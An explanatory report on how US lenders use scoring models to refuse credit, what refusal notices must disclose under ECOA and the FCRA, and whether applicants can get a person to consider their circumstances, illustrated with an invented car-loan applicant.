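# The right to human evaluation of a refused credit application

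## How does a scoring model turn down a credit application?

A right to human evaluation would let people refused credit ask for a person to weigh their circumstances. US law entitles refused applicants to reasons for the decision but gives them no general right to human evaluation. Colorado has passed a law creating a version of this right, and lawmakers elsewhere have proposed others. People disagree about whether a human reviewer would make better decisions than the lender's formula or only different ones.

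Lenders that assess applications with a formula usually use a scoring model, which applies statistics or machine learning to an applicant's data to estimate the risk of non-payment. Lenders like these models because they are fast and cheap and treat the same data the same way every time.

### From application to refusal

The lender starts with a file on the applicant. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, tells its examiners in *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007) that the file should contain the signed application, verification of the borrower's identity and some record of financial capacity, which may be a credit report or a score. The credit report comes from one or more of the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders send the bureaus monthly updates on what their customers owe and whether they pay on time,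 and the reports also include public records such as bankruptcies. The reports show late payments but usually not the reasons for them.

To build a scoring model, a lender or a specialist firm takes a sample of past accounts and sorts them into good and bad. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter on credit cards, is still a good guide to the basic method, though its text dates from 2007. It gives the normal minimum sample as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Lenders to people with strong credit typically count an account as bad if it fell 90 days behind. The modeller may start with hundreds of characteristics, looks for those that separate the two groups, and keeps a much smaller number, such as past repayment, current debt and time with the same employer. Each possible answer earns points, and the applicant's total is the score.

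Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have repaid, and lending to them just to find out would cost too much. The modeller instead makes assumptions about how they would have done, a practice called reject inference. A model's assessment of the people it leads a lender to refuse is therefore partly guesswork.

Newer models use machine learning instead of a table of points, but their output serves the same purpose. Upstart, whose software decides loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, uses machine learning on more than 100 million repayment events, according to PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations*.

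A score on its own mostly ranks people. The classic FICO score, the best-known kind in the United States, runs from 300 to 850 and ranks consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months. To turn a rank into a probability, a lender needs a chart of how often borrowers at each score go bad, and must correct it against its own experience. If the chart predicts one bad account in twenty at some score and the bank sees five in twenty, the chart is wrong for that bank, even if the score still ranks its borrowers correctly.

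The lender then sets a cutoff and refuses applicants who score below it. According to the FDIC, managers choose the cutoff by weighing the revenue they would gain by approving more people against the cost of the extra bad accounts. Two lenders using the same model can therefore set different cutoffs, and one may approve an applicant the other refuses.

Lenders also refuse applications under policy rules, which are fixed conditions that apply whatever the score. A recent bankruptcy is a common one. A better score does not help an applicant who fails a policy rule, so it matters to a refused applicant whether the score or a rule caused the refusal.

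Some applications do reach a person. Some lenders have an employee judge applications that score within a set band. Others use two scores and treat an applicant who passes one cutoff but fails the other as a grey area. Toyota Motor Credit Corporation, the carmaker's US finance arm, described a typical arrangement to investors in 2015: its system automatically approved the strongest applications and could automatically decline the riskiest, and credit analysts decided the rest. Medici List's *Toyota Motor Credit Corp*, an automated summary of the company's filings, indicates much the same arrangement in 2026. The software vendor defi SOLUTIONS advises lenders to send a person the files with little credit history, conflicting data or a loan amount above some threshold. An applicant who scores well below the cutoff and has a clear, consistent record of late payments fits none of those descriptions.

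An override is a decision by a person that departs from the model's result. The FDIC tells examiners to expect "considerable caution" with overrides where the model predicts losses well. It warns that a lender with very many overrides might as well have no cutoff, and that overrides make it harder to check later whether the model works. A bank that wanted to make many exceptions would therefore have to justify them to its examiner.

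A lender that refuses a credit application has taken what US law calls an adverse action. The term also covers withdrawing credit or changing its terms unfavourably. In each case, the lender must give a statement of reasons.

### How often no person takes part

The clearest figures on automation come from online personal lending. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reports that 91% of the loans Upstart arranged in the third quarter of 2025 were fully automatic. Upstart itself puts the figure at more than 90% for its whole business, which includes personal loans, car loans, home equity lines and small-dollar loans. It specifies "no human intervention by Upstart", which leaves open what its partner banks do. At OppFi, another online lender, the chief executive reported an "auto-approval rate" of 79% for the fourth quarter of 2025. This more probably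 means that nearly four in five approvals needed no person than that the software approved nearly four in five applications, as PYMNTS understood it.

The evidence for car loans is less direct. Harris, in *Chase Auto eyes automated booking, AI improvements*, reports that Chase Auto now decides 80% of applications within minutes, up from 60% a few years ago. That speed suggests automation but doesn't prove it, since an analyst can also refuse an application in a few minutes. The volume of applications also suggests automation. Ally's *2025 Annual Report* gives 15.5 million car finance applications decided in the year, or about 62,000 every working day, at a company with 10,000 employees across all its businesses, most of whom are not credit analysts.

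Credit cards draw the most applications. *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report to Congress by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, shows that mass-market card issuers received more than 150 million applications in 2024 and approved 67.7 million. More than 80 million applications were therefore not approved, though they came from fewer people, since many apply more than once. For general-purpose cards, the approval rate was 41% overall, 31% for applicants with near-prime scores, the tier just below prime, and 13% for those with subprime scores or worse. Car lenders approve a much larger share of applications, 70.9% in February 2026 according to Cox Automotive (2026) and 71.0% in April according to Used Car News' *Auto Credit Availability Gives Mixed Signals* (2026).

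None of these figures measures the share of refusals that no person saw, which matters most for a right to human review. The automation rates at Upstart and OppFi count only loans that went through. Refusals may be less automated than approvals, because lenders are most eager to speed up applications from people with excellent credit and may leave doubtful ones to staff. But card issuers refuse tens of millions of applications a year, and it is hard to see how they could do that without automation.

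### An invented applicant

In this invented example, Ana asks for a $12,000 car loan. Her score is 618 and the lender's cutoff is 640. Her score is low because she made two payments late during a hospital stay fourteen months ago. Her income has since recovered.

The lender earns $900 if a borrower repays a loan like this and loses $9,000 if the borrower defaults. Write *p* for the chance of default. The lender's expected profit is then

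900 × (1 − *p*) − 9,000 × *p* = 900 − 9,900 × *p*

which comes to zero when *p* is 900/9,900, or 9.1%. Below that risk the loan makes money on average, and above it the loan loses money. Because a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, small differences in risk matter a lot: each extra percentage point takes $99 off the expected profit.

People with Ana's score default 12% of the time. At that rate the lender expects to lose $288 on the loan, so it refuses. Given the information the lender has, this is a sensible decision.

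Suppose that people with a history like Ana's default only 7% of the time when a temporary illness caused it. At that rate, the same loan has an expected gain of $207, so the lender has turned away a profitable customer and left Ana without a car loan.

Both default rates can be correct. The 12% is an average over everyone who scores 618, including both people who paid late because of a temporary illness and people who are short of money every month. If one in ten of them is like Ana, the rest default at about 12.6% and the group still averages 12%, so the lender could check its chart against its results every year and find no error.

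The model lacks financial context, meaning facts about an applicant's circumstances that it did not use or could not interpret. Here the missing fact is the hospital stay. The recovery in her income may be missing too, if the model gives income little weight or works from the credit report alone.

The case for lending to Ana rests entirely on the 7%, and the lender probably doesn't have that number, because it refuses people like her and never sees them repay. Even if it did lend to them, it would need the records of nearly 600 such borrowers to tell a true rate of 7% from the break-even 9.1% with ordinary statistical confidence. A person reviewing Ana's application would also be making an estimate, and from less data, with only one file and a sympathetic story to go on.

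The story also has to be true. Suppose the reviewer approves everyone at 618 who reports a past illness, and the people who made the illness up default at the 12.6% rate. Then the lender makes money on these loans only if more than about 62% of the stories are genuine. Hospital bills and recent payslips would help to identify the genuine ones, but the cost of collecting and reading these documents comes out of the $207.

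Whether a second look could help Ana depends on its terms. In a reconsideration, the lender reviews the refusal using its original model, cutoff and rules. Unless some input changes, her score of 618 is still below the cutoff of 640, and she is refused again. In an independent determination, someone makes a new decision without deferring to the model's result and may reach a different one. Only this reviewer can decide that the hospital stay outweighs the score.

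### Wrong data, a wrong model, or a misleading record

People who say that a computer unfairly refused them credit may be making quite different complaints, and human review is the right remedy for only some of these.

The data may be wrong. Perhaps Ana always paid on time but her card company reported otherwise. An incomplete record can also lower her score. The FDIC notes that when a bank doesn't report a customer's credit limit, a model may use the highest past balance instead, which can make the customer look closer to the limit than they are. The CFPB (2026) received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, and PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* (2026) counts 5.8 million about credit reporting. Complaints are not proven errors, and the CFPB says that credit repair firms, among others, misuse the complaint process. Where the data are wrong, the remedy is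 to correct them and run the model again, which requires no judgement about Ana's character or prospects.

The model may be wrong. A lender might apply a model built on borrowers with strong credit to people with weak credit, which the FDIC warns against, or keep using one whose data come only from years of economic growth. Every model is somewhat out of date when it is first used, because it relies on old accounts and takes time to build. If people who score 618 actually default 8% of the time, not 12%, the lender is passing up an expected $108 on each of them, whether or not they were ill. Reviewing only Ana's file would not change the result for the others, so the lender needs to fix the model or at least move the cutoff.

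The data may also be right but misleading, as in Ana's case. She did pay late twice, and 12% of people with her score do default. Her credit report contains no error to correct, and a routine check of the model would find it accurate. The model could still be called wrong, since in principle a better one would include illness as a variable, and lenders that gather more data may come closer to that. But a model can only use facts that reach the lender in a form it can process for every applicant, and a hospital stay fourteen months ago generally isn't one of them.

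This last complaint most needs a person, or at least some way for the applicant to give the lender new facts. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that considers credit history must also consider, on request, information tending to show that the history does not accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness (CFPB, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). To use that provision, Ana would first have to know that her credit history was the problem.

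## What must a US lender tell a refused applicant?

The lender has to send Ana a notice, from which she would learn that her credit history was the problem. Two federal laws govern the notice's contents. ECOA requires the lender to give its reasons. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to disclose any score it relied on and explain how she can check the report for mistakes. A lender can meet both duties in one letter.

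### Why Congress required reasons

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Senate committee's report on the changes (Senate Report 94-589) called this duty "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination. A lender that has to explain each refusal will find it harder to refuse people because of their race or sex. The committee also wanted applicants to learn how lenders judged them so they could improve their credit, and expected the notices to help competition.

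The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes another of the committee's hopes, that applicants could correct the mistake where a lender "may have acted on misinformation or inadequate information". A payment wrongly reported as late would be misinformation, while Ana's missing hospital stay is closer to inadequate information. The committee's words seem to cover her, but Congress required lenders only to give reasons, not to consider any missing facts the applicant then supplied.

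### What the lender must send, and when

Within 30 days of an application being complete, the lender must approve the loan, refuse it, make a counteroffer or ask for what is missing, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action* explains. An application is complete when the lender has all the information it normally considers, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule in Regulation B. Ana's lender doesn't normally ask about illness, so her application is complete even if it doesn't mention her hospital stay.

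A refusal notice must be in writing. It must describe the action taken, give the lender's name and address, set out ECOA's ban on discrimination and name the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The lender must also either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so, and the lender has 30 days to answer (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). She might therefore not get the reasons until about four months after completing her application.

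The lender might offer Ana $8,000 instead of refusing outright. If she accepts this counteroffer, the law does not treat the lender's decision as an adverse action, so ECOA gives her no right to know why she didn't get the other $4,000. If she doesn't accept, the lender must send her an adverse action notice within 90 days of the counteroffer, unless it included one in the counteroffer letter. The lender doesn't have to keep the offer open for those 90 days.

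If an application lacks something the applicant could supply, such as proof of income, the lender can send a notice of incompleteness that lists what it needs and sets a deadline. If the applicant never replies, the lender has no further duty to notify her, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a Federal Reserve guide. If she replies late, the lender can make her apply again. A lender that lacks the data to decide can instead refuse at once and give incompleteness as its reason. But if it already has enough data to refuse her on other grounds, it must give those grounds.

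### How lenders choose the reasons

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the link to repayment looks odd, as with the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car. Regulation B sets no number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

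The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant can therefore receive an accurate notice and still not know what to change.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a points-based score to choose its reasons for refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they give much the same results.

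The choice can matter. Suppose that the lender calculates Ana's 618 from her credit report, using five factors:

| Factor | Ana's points | Average just above the cutoff | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Late payments | 92 | 125 | 33 | 150 | 58 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 118 | 121 | 3 | 152 | 34 |
| Length of credit history | 131 | 128 | −3 | 137 | 6 |
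| Recent applications for credit | 139 | 134 | −5 | 142 | 3 |
| Number and type of accounts | 138 | 136 | −2 | 139 | 1 |
| Total | 618 | 644 | 26 | 720 | 102 |

Ana's late payments are her only real problem compared with people who barely passed, but compared with all applicants, she also has high card balances. She can't undo the late payments, but she may be able to pay down her cards. Lowering her balances to the average for all applicants would raise her score 34 points to 652, above the cutoff of 640. If the lender compares her only with people who barely passed, she may never learn from its stated reasons that paying down her cards could help.

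When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be scored factors. If she passed the scoring stage and an analyst then turned her down, they must be things the analyst reviewed, even if the score had already used the same facts. If her score fell in a grey area and an analyst made the decision, they must come from both the score and the analyst's review.

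A lender that refuses someone under a policy rule must name the specific factor, such as a bankruptcy. It does not have to say that the factor led to an automatic refusal, so the applicant may not know whether a better score would have helped.

### Getting reasons out of a complex model

A points table makes it fairly easy to work out how much each factor contributed to a refusal, because the factors add up. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender needs a further calculation to separate their contributions.

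Suppose that Ana's lender uses a model of this kind. It predicts a 12% risk of default for her and 6% for a typical approved applicant, and the two applicants differ only in their late payments and card balances. Software can start with the typical applicant and swap in Ana's details one at a time. With Ana's late payments and the typical applicant's balances, the predicted risk is 8%. With Ana's balances and the typical applicant's payment record, it is 7%. Late payments therefore add two percentage points if the software swaps them in first and five if it swaps them in second. The balances add one point if they go first and four if they go second.

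A common solution, called Shapley values, averages each factor's effect over every possible order. Late payments then account for 3.5 points and balances for 2.5, which together make up the six-point gap. The lender reports the factors with the largest shares. With hundreds of factors there are too many orders to try, so the software takes samples or shortcuts. The shares also depend on the choice of comparison applicant, and some combinations the software tests may not resemble any real borrower.

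The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, it concluded that lenders must give applicants specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use. A lender could not use a model that left it unable to give accurate reasons, and could not excuse itself by saying that its model was too complicated to understand. The CFPB added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to check those approximations, which might be impossible for the least interpretable models.

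The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the government's sample forms if the listed reasons were not the real ones. In one of its examples, as relayed by the law firm BH Law PLLC, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough if a model refused someone because of their profession.

### Are the circulars still in force?

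The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it explained that it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on firms, that it is cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had good reason to rely on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The CFPB objected in the notice to the legal reasoning in some of its other guidance but identified no error in either circular.

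The withdrawal changed the law less than it might seem to. Circulars never imposed legal duties on lenders, as the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, points out that the statutes, regulations and official commentary did not change, and that courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive (NCLC (2025)). This seems right. The commentary still requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they used, with no exception for complex models. Separate commentary on the sample forms, quoted in Circular 2022-03, bars lenders from ticking the nearest box when the real reason isn't on the list.

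Enforcement has probably changed more. In the same notice, the CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritize cases against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Other regulators can still act, and applicants can sue. The time limit for an ECOA lawsuit is five years, up from two before 2010, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

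The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the main changes concern how the regulation defines discrimination, what counts as discouraging applicants, and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the duty to give reasons.

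A trade magazine article, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), describes a new "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject, dated 5 May 2026. The CFPB's own list of publications, *Recent updates*, includes no such circular, and the description closely matches Circular 2022-03. Liput probably got the number and date wrong.

### What the FCRA adds

A lender must give the FCRA notice when it bases an adverse action wholly or partly on a credit report. The U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* obliges the lender to notify the applicant and disclose any numerical credit score it used. The lender must also disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

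These factors explain only the score, but ECOA requires reasons for the decision. A lender might refuse someone with an excellent score because their income is too low for the loan, and a list of score factors would not show that. The official commentary therefore does not let lenders substitute the score factors for the statement of reasons. A lender also cannot simply write that it used a credit report. If it refused the applicant because of overdue debts, it has to give that as the reason.

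The lender must also name the company that supplied the report. It must tell the applicant that she has the right to a free copy if she asks within 60 days, and the right to dispute "the accuracy or completeness of any information" in the report (U.S. Code, 2010).

A refused applicant's right to see and dispute the information used depends on where the lender got it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If a lender buys the record from a reporting company, the applicant can get the report and dispute it. If a landlord gives it directly to the lender, there may be no credit report to request. In that case, the FCRA lets the applicant write to the lender within 60 days and ask what kind of information it used.

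### The notice Ana would receive

Suppose that the lender picks its reasons by comparing Ana with people who barely passed. A letter based on the CFPB's sample form, with the passage on discrimination shortened, might read:

A refusal letter from Example Auto Finance, 1 Main Street, Springfield, dated 2 March 2026, could read: "Dear Ana, We have refused your application for a $12,000 car loan. The principal reason is delinquent past or present credit obligations with others. We based this decision partly on a report from Example Credit Bureau, 2 Main Street, Springfield, telephone 800-555-0100. The bureau did not make the decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You can get a free copy of the report from the bureau if you ask within 60 days, and you have the right to dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete with the bureau. Your credit score, which we calculated from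 that report on 27 February 2026, was 618 on a scale of 300 to 850. The key factors that lowered it were late payments, card balances relative to limits, length of credit history and recent applications for credit. Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex, marital status or age. The Federal Trade Commission oversees our compliance with this law."

Ana now knows that her late payments counted against her, and the score factors give her a hint about her card balances. She doesn't know that the cutoff was 640, how many points she lost for the late payments, or whether any person looked at her application. Federal law doesn't require the lender to disclose any of this. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require lenders to disclose their use of AI in such decisions (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

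She could write back to explain the hospital stay, but the rules on these notices don't require the lender to read her letter, answer it or have someone look at her application again. Regulation B's separate duty to consider information about a misleading credit history might help her, but the lender doesn't have to mention that duty in the notice. The only challenge the notice describes is a dispute with the credit bureau, which did not refuse her.

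### What a dispute can correct

To dispute an entry, Ana tells the bureau what she thinks is wrong. The bureau must investigate free of charge, and passes the dispute to her card company, which supplied the information. The card company checks its records and reports back. The bureau generally has 30 days to finish, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.

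If the bureau deletes an entry, Ana can have it notify any lender that received her report in the past six months. The FCRA does not require that lender to reopen a refused application, so she would probably have to apply again. Bureaus also do not always investigate disputes properly. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for failing to do so, an order listed in *CFPB Updates*, a bulletin from NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors. Four months later, the CFPB withdrew a circular on how bureaus should handle disputes, along with other guidance.

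A flawless investigation would not help Ana either, because her card company would confirm the two late payments. She could argue that the report is incomplete because it omits her hospital stay, but the FCRA does not require a card company to record why a customer paid late.

If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, she can add a short statement to her file, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports must include the statement or a summary of it. But a model that scores only payment dates, balances and similar data would still give her 618, so the statement could help only if someone at the lender read it.

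## Does US law already make lenders consider an applicant's circumstances?

US law requires this in some cases. If the applicant asks, Regulation B requires lenders to consider evidence that a credit history is misleading. More detailed rules apply to mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and, in many states, to the price of car and home insurance. The Regulation B duty is the main one for a car loan like Ana's, but it is weaker than it looks.

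### The duty to consider a misleading credit history

In the current text published by the CFPB, section 1002.6(b)(6)(ii) requires a lender to consider, on the applicant's request, "any information the applicant may present that tends to indicate" that their credit history "does not accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness". The duty applies to any lender that, like Ana's, considers credit history when it evaluates similarly qualified applicants for a similar type and amount of credit.

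Ana can use this provision even if her credit report has no mistakes. Her card company reported both late payments correctly, so a dispute under the FCRA would fail. But Regulation B covers correct records that give the wrong idea of how likely an applicant is to repay. Her hospital bills and recent payslips suggest that hers does, and the provision doesn't require proof.

Lenders that use scoring models are not exempt from this duty. An early version of Regulation B, the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1977), set separate rules for how lenders could use an applicant's age in points-based systems and in human judgement, but it made no such distinction for credit history. The Board could have excused scoring models in the same way if it had wanted to.

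Under the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.6*, a lender may use human judgement to weigh facts outside the score without changing the legal status of the scoring part of its system. That status matters because Regulation B lets a lender score an applicant's age only if its system is statistically sound.

### A rule written with divorce in mind

When Congress passed ECOA in 1974, the law covered only discrimination based on sex or marital status (Federal Reserve Board, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, 2003). Many married women at the time had little credit history in their own names, or a history that reflected their husbands' behaviour. Congress added race, national origin and other grounds in 1976.

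The 1977 regulation states the duty in almost the same words as today's, between two rules about spouses' credit accounts. The first requires lenders to consider the history of accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse. The second lets an applicant rely on an account in a spouse's or former spouse's name if she can show that it reflects her own creditworthiness. According to BankersOnline's *The Regulation B Commentary Is Proposed*, a trade article from January 1996, these rules were originally meant to help women whose marital status had recently changed prove how they had actually handled credit.

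The Federal Reserve Board, which ran Regulation B until the CFPB took over most of it in 2011, tried to explain the duty more fully in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1995), a set of proposed changes to the commentary. One example is an applicant whose credit report shows late payments on a mortgage she held jointly with a former husband. If she can prove that he alone was responsible for them, for instance with documents that transferred the house to him and released her from the debt, the lender "must disregard" both the debt and the late payments.

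That example would have given the duty real force by requiring the lender to do more than read her documents. But it isn't in today's commentary. The Board received about 70 comments, most of them from financial institutions and their lawyers, and changed several parts of its proposal in response before issuing the final commentary (1996).

Ana's lender could argue from this history that the duty concerns marriage, not illness, but the wording favours Ana. The duty covers "any information" and doesn't mention spouses, though the rules on either side of it do. Even the 1995 example would give her only limited help, because the divorced applicant could show that someone else had failed to pay. Ana herself failed to pay, and wants the lender to accept that her reason makes a repeat less likely.

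### What "consider" requires

Ana has to ask, and her lender doesn't have to mention in the refusal notice that she can. The regulation doesn't specify when she must ask. It governs how a lender evaluates an applicant, so her lender could reply that it finished evaluating her when it refused her. It would be safer for her to apply again, attach her documents and cite the section in a covering letter. The new application might lower her score by a few points, because scoring models often count recent applications against people.

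The lender must consider what she sends but doesn't have to accept it. Filing her letter unread would clearly break the rule, but the rule allows an analyst to read her file carefully, decide that 12% is still the best estimate of her risk, and refuse her again.

Many lenders would probably fall in between. Suppose an employee reads the letter but has no power to approve anyone who scores below 640. Ana could argue that the lender has not considered a fact if it could not have changed the result. This seems a fair reading of "consider", but neither the regulation nor the commentary defines the word. They also don't require a person to do the considering, so a lender might well satisfy the rule by having software read the letter and adjust her estimated risk.

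Lenders can also argue from the commentary, which lets them restrict the types of credit history and credit references they consider, as long as they treat all applicants alike regardless of sex, marital status and the other protected characteristics. A federal court in Wisconsin relied on this passage in *Kolodzinski v. Pentagon Federal Credit Union*. *Lender's Requirement of Dispute-Free Credit Report Does Not Violate ECOA* (2018) describes the case on Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog of the law firm that represented the credit union.

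John Kolodzinski applied to a credit union for a home equity loan while disputing five accounts on his credit report. The credit union would not proceed until he removed the disputes. When he did, his score fell below its minimum, and it refused him. He sued under ECOA's ban on discriminating against people who exercise their consumer credit rights, and lost. The court held that the credit union could consider only reports without disputes, since he had not alleged that it treated other applicants differently.

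Ana's hospital bills are evidence about what her credit history means, which the regulation deals with separately from types of credit history and credit reference. A lender that ignored the bills might still cite the case, arguing that they are a type of information it never considers. But Kolodzinski also relied on a different part of the law, so the court did not have to decide how far the duty to consider misleading history extends. Courts seem to have said very little about this question.

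Under the same comment, a lender must, on request, consider credit information that never reached a bureau if it would consider that kind of information in a bureau's report. The 1995 proposal's example was cancelled cheques showing payments on a car loan from a finance company that doesn't report to the bureaus. If Ana had repaid such a loan on time, those cheques might help her application more than her hospital bills would, because her lender already knows what a repaid car loan implies about risk.

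If the lender ignores Ana's request, she can sue. The 1977 regulation let applicants recover their actual losses, their legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and ECOA still sets the same cap on punitive damages in individual cases. The regulation excused lenders who failed to consider information because of an inadvertent error, and the current one has a similar exception. The 1977 definition of inadvertent errors covered only mechanical, electronic or clerical errors that happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them, so a lender with no procedure for reading letters like Ana's would struggle to use this excuse.

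She would have more trouble proving a violation. If the lender writes back that it considered her information and reached the same decision, she can't tell from the letter whether anyone opened the attachments. A lawsuit could force the lender to produce its records, but few people would sue over a $12,000 car loan.

### A stricter rule for some kinds of income

Regulation B is much stricter about certain kinds of income, including part-time wages, pensions, public assistance, alimony and child support. Under the CFPB's commentary, lenders must judge whether such income is reliable from each applicant's actual circumstances and may not rely on statistics about groups.

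Suppose Ana now earns $1,500 a month from a part-time job. Her lender can't treat that as $1,200 just because part-time workers as a group lose their jobs more often. It could discount the income if it knew her own contract was about to end.

A lender can satisfy this rule without having a person examine applicants' circumstances. It doesn't have to consider income at all, and if it does, it can add up the income the applicant states and accept the total. It must make the individual assessment only if it wants to count some of this income at less than face value, which a fully automated lender can always avoid doing.

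The rule would protect Ana's new income but does nothing about her late payments. It may even weaken her argument about them, because the regulators said explicitly when they wanted lenders to examine an applicant's circumstances individually, and they wrote nothing similar about credit history.

### A note in the credit file

Ana could instead try to add her explanation to her credit report. The FCRA allows a consumer to add a short statement after an unresolved dispute, but the dispute has to concern the accuracy or completeness of an entry, and Ana agrees that she paid late.

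Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, long the main enforcer of the FCRA, took the view in their guidance that a bureau may accept a statement that only gives a reason for not paying, such as a sudden illness or a layoff, but doesn't have to. The bureau might therefore add Ana's hundred words to her file, but she probably has no right to make it do so.

The note would not change her score, because FICO says its scores do not factor in these statements. An analyst who reads the full report might see the note, but Ana could reach the same analyst by sending the lender her documents, which are also better evidence than her own account.

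### When a low score sends a mortgage to a person

If Ana were applying for a mortgage, she might have a better chance of having a person review her application. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgages that private lenders make to people who often have modest savings or imperfect credit. Because the FHA bears most of the loss when a borrower defaults, it can tell lenders how to evaluate applications.

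Lenders run most applications through an FHA scorecard called TOTAL, which classifies each one as "accept" or "refer". HUD's handbook for lenders requires an underwriter to assess each "refer" by hand, which is called manual underwriting, and lenders may not turn a borrower down on the scorecard's result alone.

The underwriter has discretion but works within written limits. HUD introduced the main ones in 2014 and later moved them into the handbook. They cap the borrower's housing costs and total debt payments as shares of gross monthly income, and the caps rise if the borrower has certain financial strengths, called compensating factors:

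| Credit score | Compensating factors | Maximum housing costs | Maximum debt payments, including housing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 500 to 579 | Make no difference | 31% | 43% |
| 580 or more | None | 31% | 43% |
| 580 or more | One | 37% | 47% |
| 580 or more | Two | 40% | 50% |

The factors include savings to cover at least three monthly mortgage payments on an ordinary house, a new housing payment only slightly higher than the old one, and enough income left after bills for a family of the borrower's size. Borrowers whose only debts are housing costs and a few minor exceptions have a separate limit of 40% on both measures.

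A compensating factor is a reason to think that the borrower can afford the loan, whatever happened before, so illness is not on the list. The underwriter considers past misfortune separately, when reviewing the credit history. If the borrower's recent payment record falls short of the handbook's standard, the underwriter must work out whether the late payments came from disregard for debts, an inability to manage them or extenuating circumstances, and document the conclusion.

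Suppose Ana applies for an FHA mortgage with a gross income of $4,000 a month. Her housing costs would be $1,400 (35% of her income) and her total debt payments, including housing, would be $1,800 (45%). If the scorecard refers her application, the basic limits are 31% and 43%. She exceeds both but is within the limits for someone with one compensating factor. Savings of $4,200, enough for three monthly housing payments, would count as that factor.

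The underwriter might never need to hear about the hospital. The handbook's standard for credit cards concerns serious lateness in the past twelve months, and Ana's late payments were fourteen months ago. If the late payments had been more recent and serious enough to count, the underwriter would have to explain them, so her hospital records would matter. Manual underwriting would therefore help Ana mainly because, under its written rules, older problems count less, and only secondarily because a person could listen to her story.

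The FHA has used this route on a large scale. In 2019 it changed its scorecard to refer more of its riskiest applications to underwriters, and officials expected the change to affect roughly 40,000 to 50,000 loans a year, or 4% to 5% of those it insured. That forecast doesn't show how many of the referred borrowers underwriters approved. Default rates on manually underwritten loans would also be little guide to the underwriters' judgement without a fair comparison group, because the scorecard sends them the riskier files.

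The FHA also lets lenders set stricter standards than its own, and many don't offer manual underwriting, which takes more staff time and produces loans that are more likely to default. A borrower whose application the scorecard refers for manual underwriting may therefore have to look for another lender. The FHA's scorecard and handbook don't apply to Ana's car loan.

### Illness, divorce and job loss in insurance

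State insurance laws come closer to describing Ana's problem. In most states, insurers can use credit information to price car and home insurance, because people with poor credit histories tend to make more claims. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of state lawmakers, wrote a model act that states can copy or adapt to regulate this practice. Many have adopted its section on "extraordinary life circumstances".

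Under that section, a customer can write to the insurer and ask for an exception if a listed event has directly influenced her credit information. The list includes serious illness or injury to her or a close relative, the death of a spouse, child or parent, divorce, identity theft, military deployment overseas, and the involuntary loss of a job for three months or more. The insurer must then make "reasonable exceptions" to its rates or underwriting rules. It must also tell customers that exceptions are available, which Regulation B doesn't require lenders to do.

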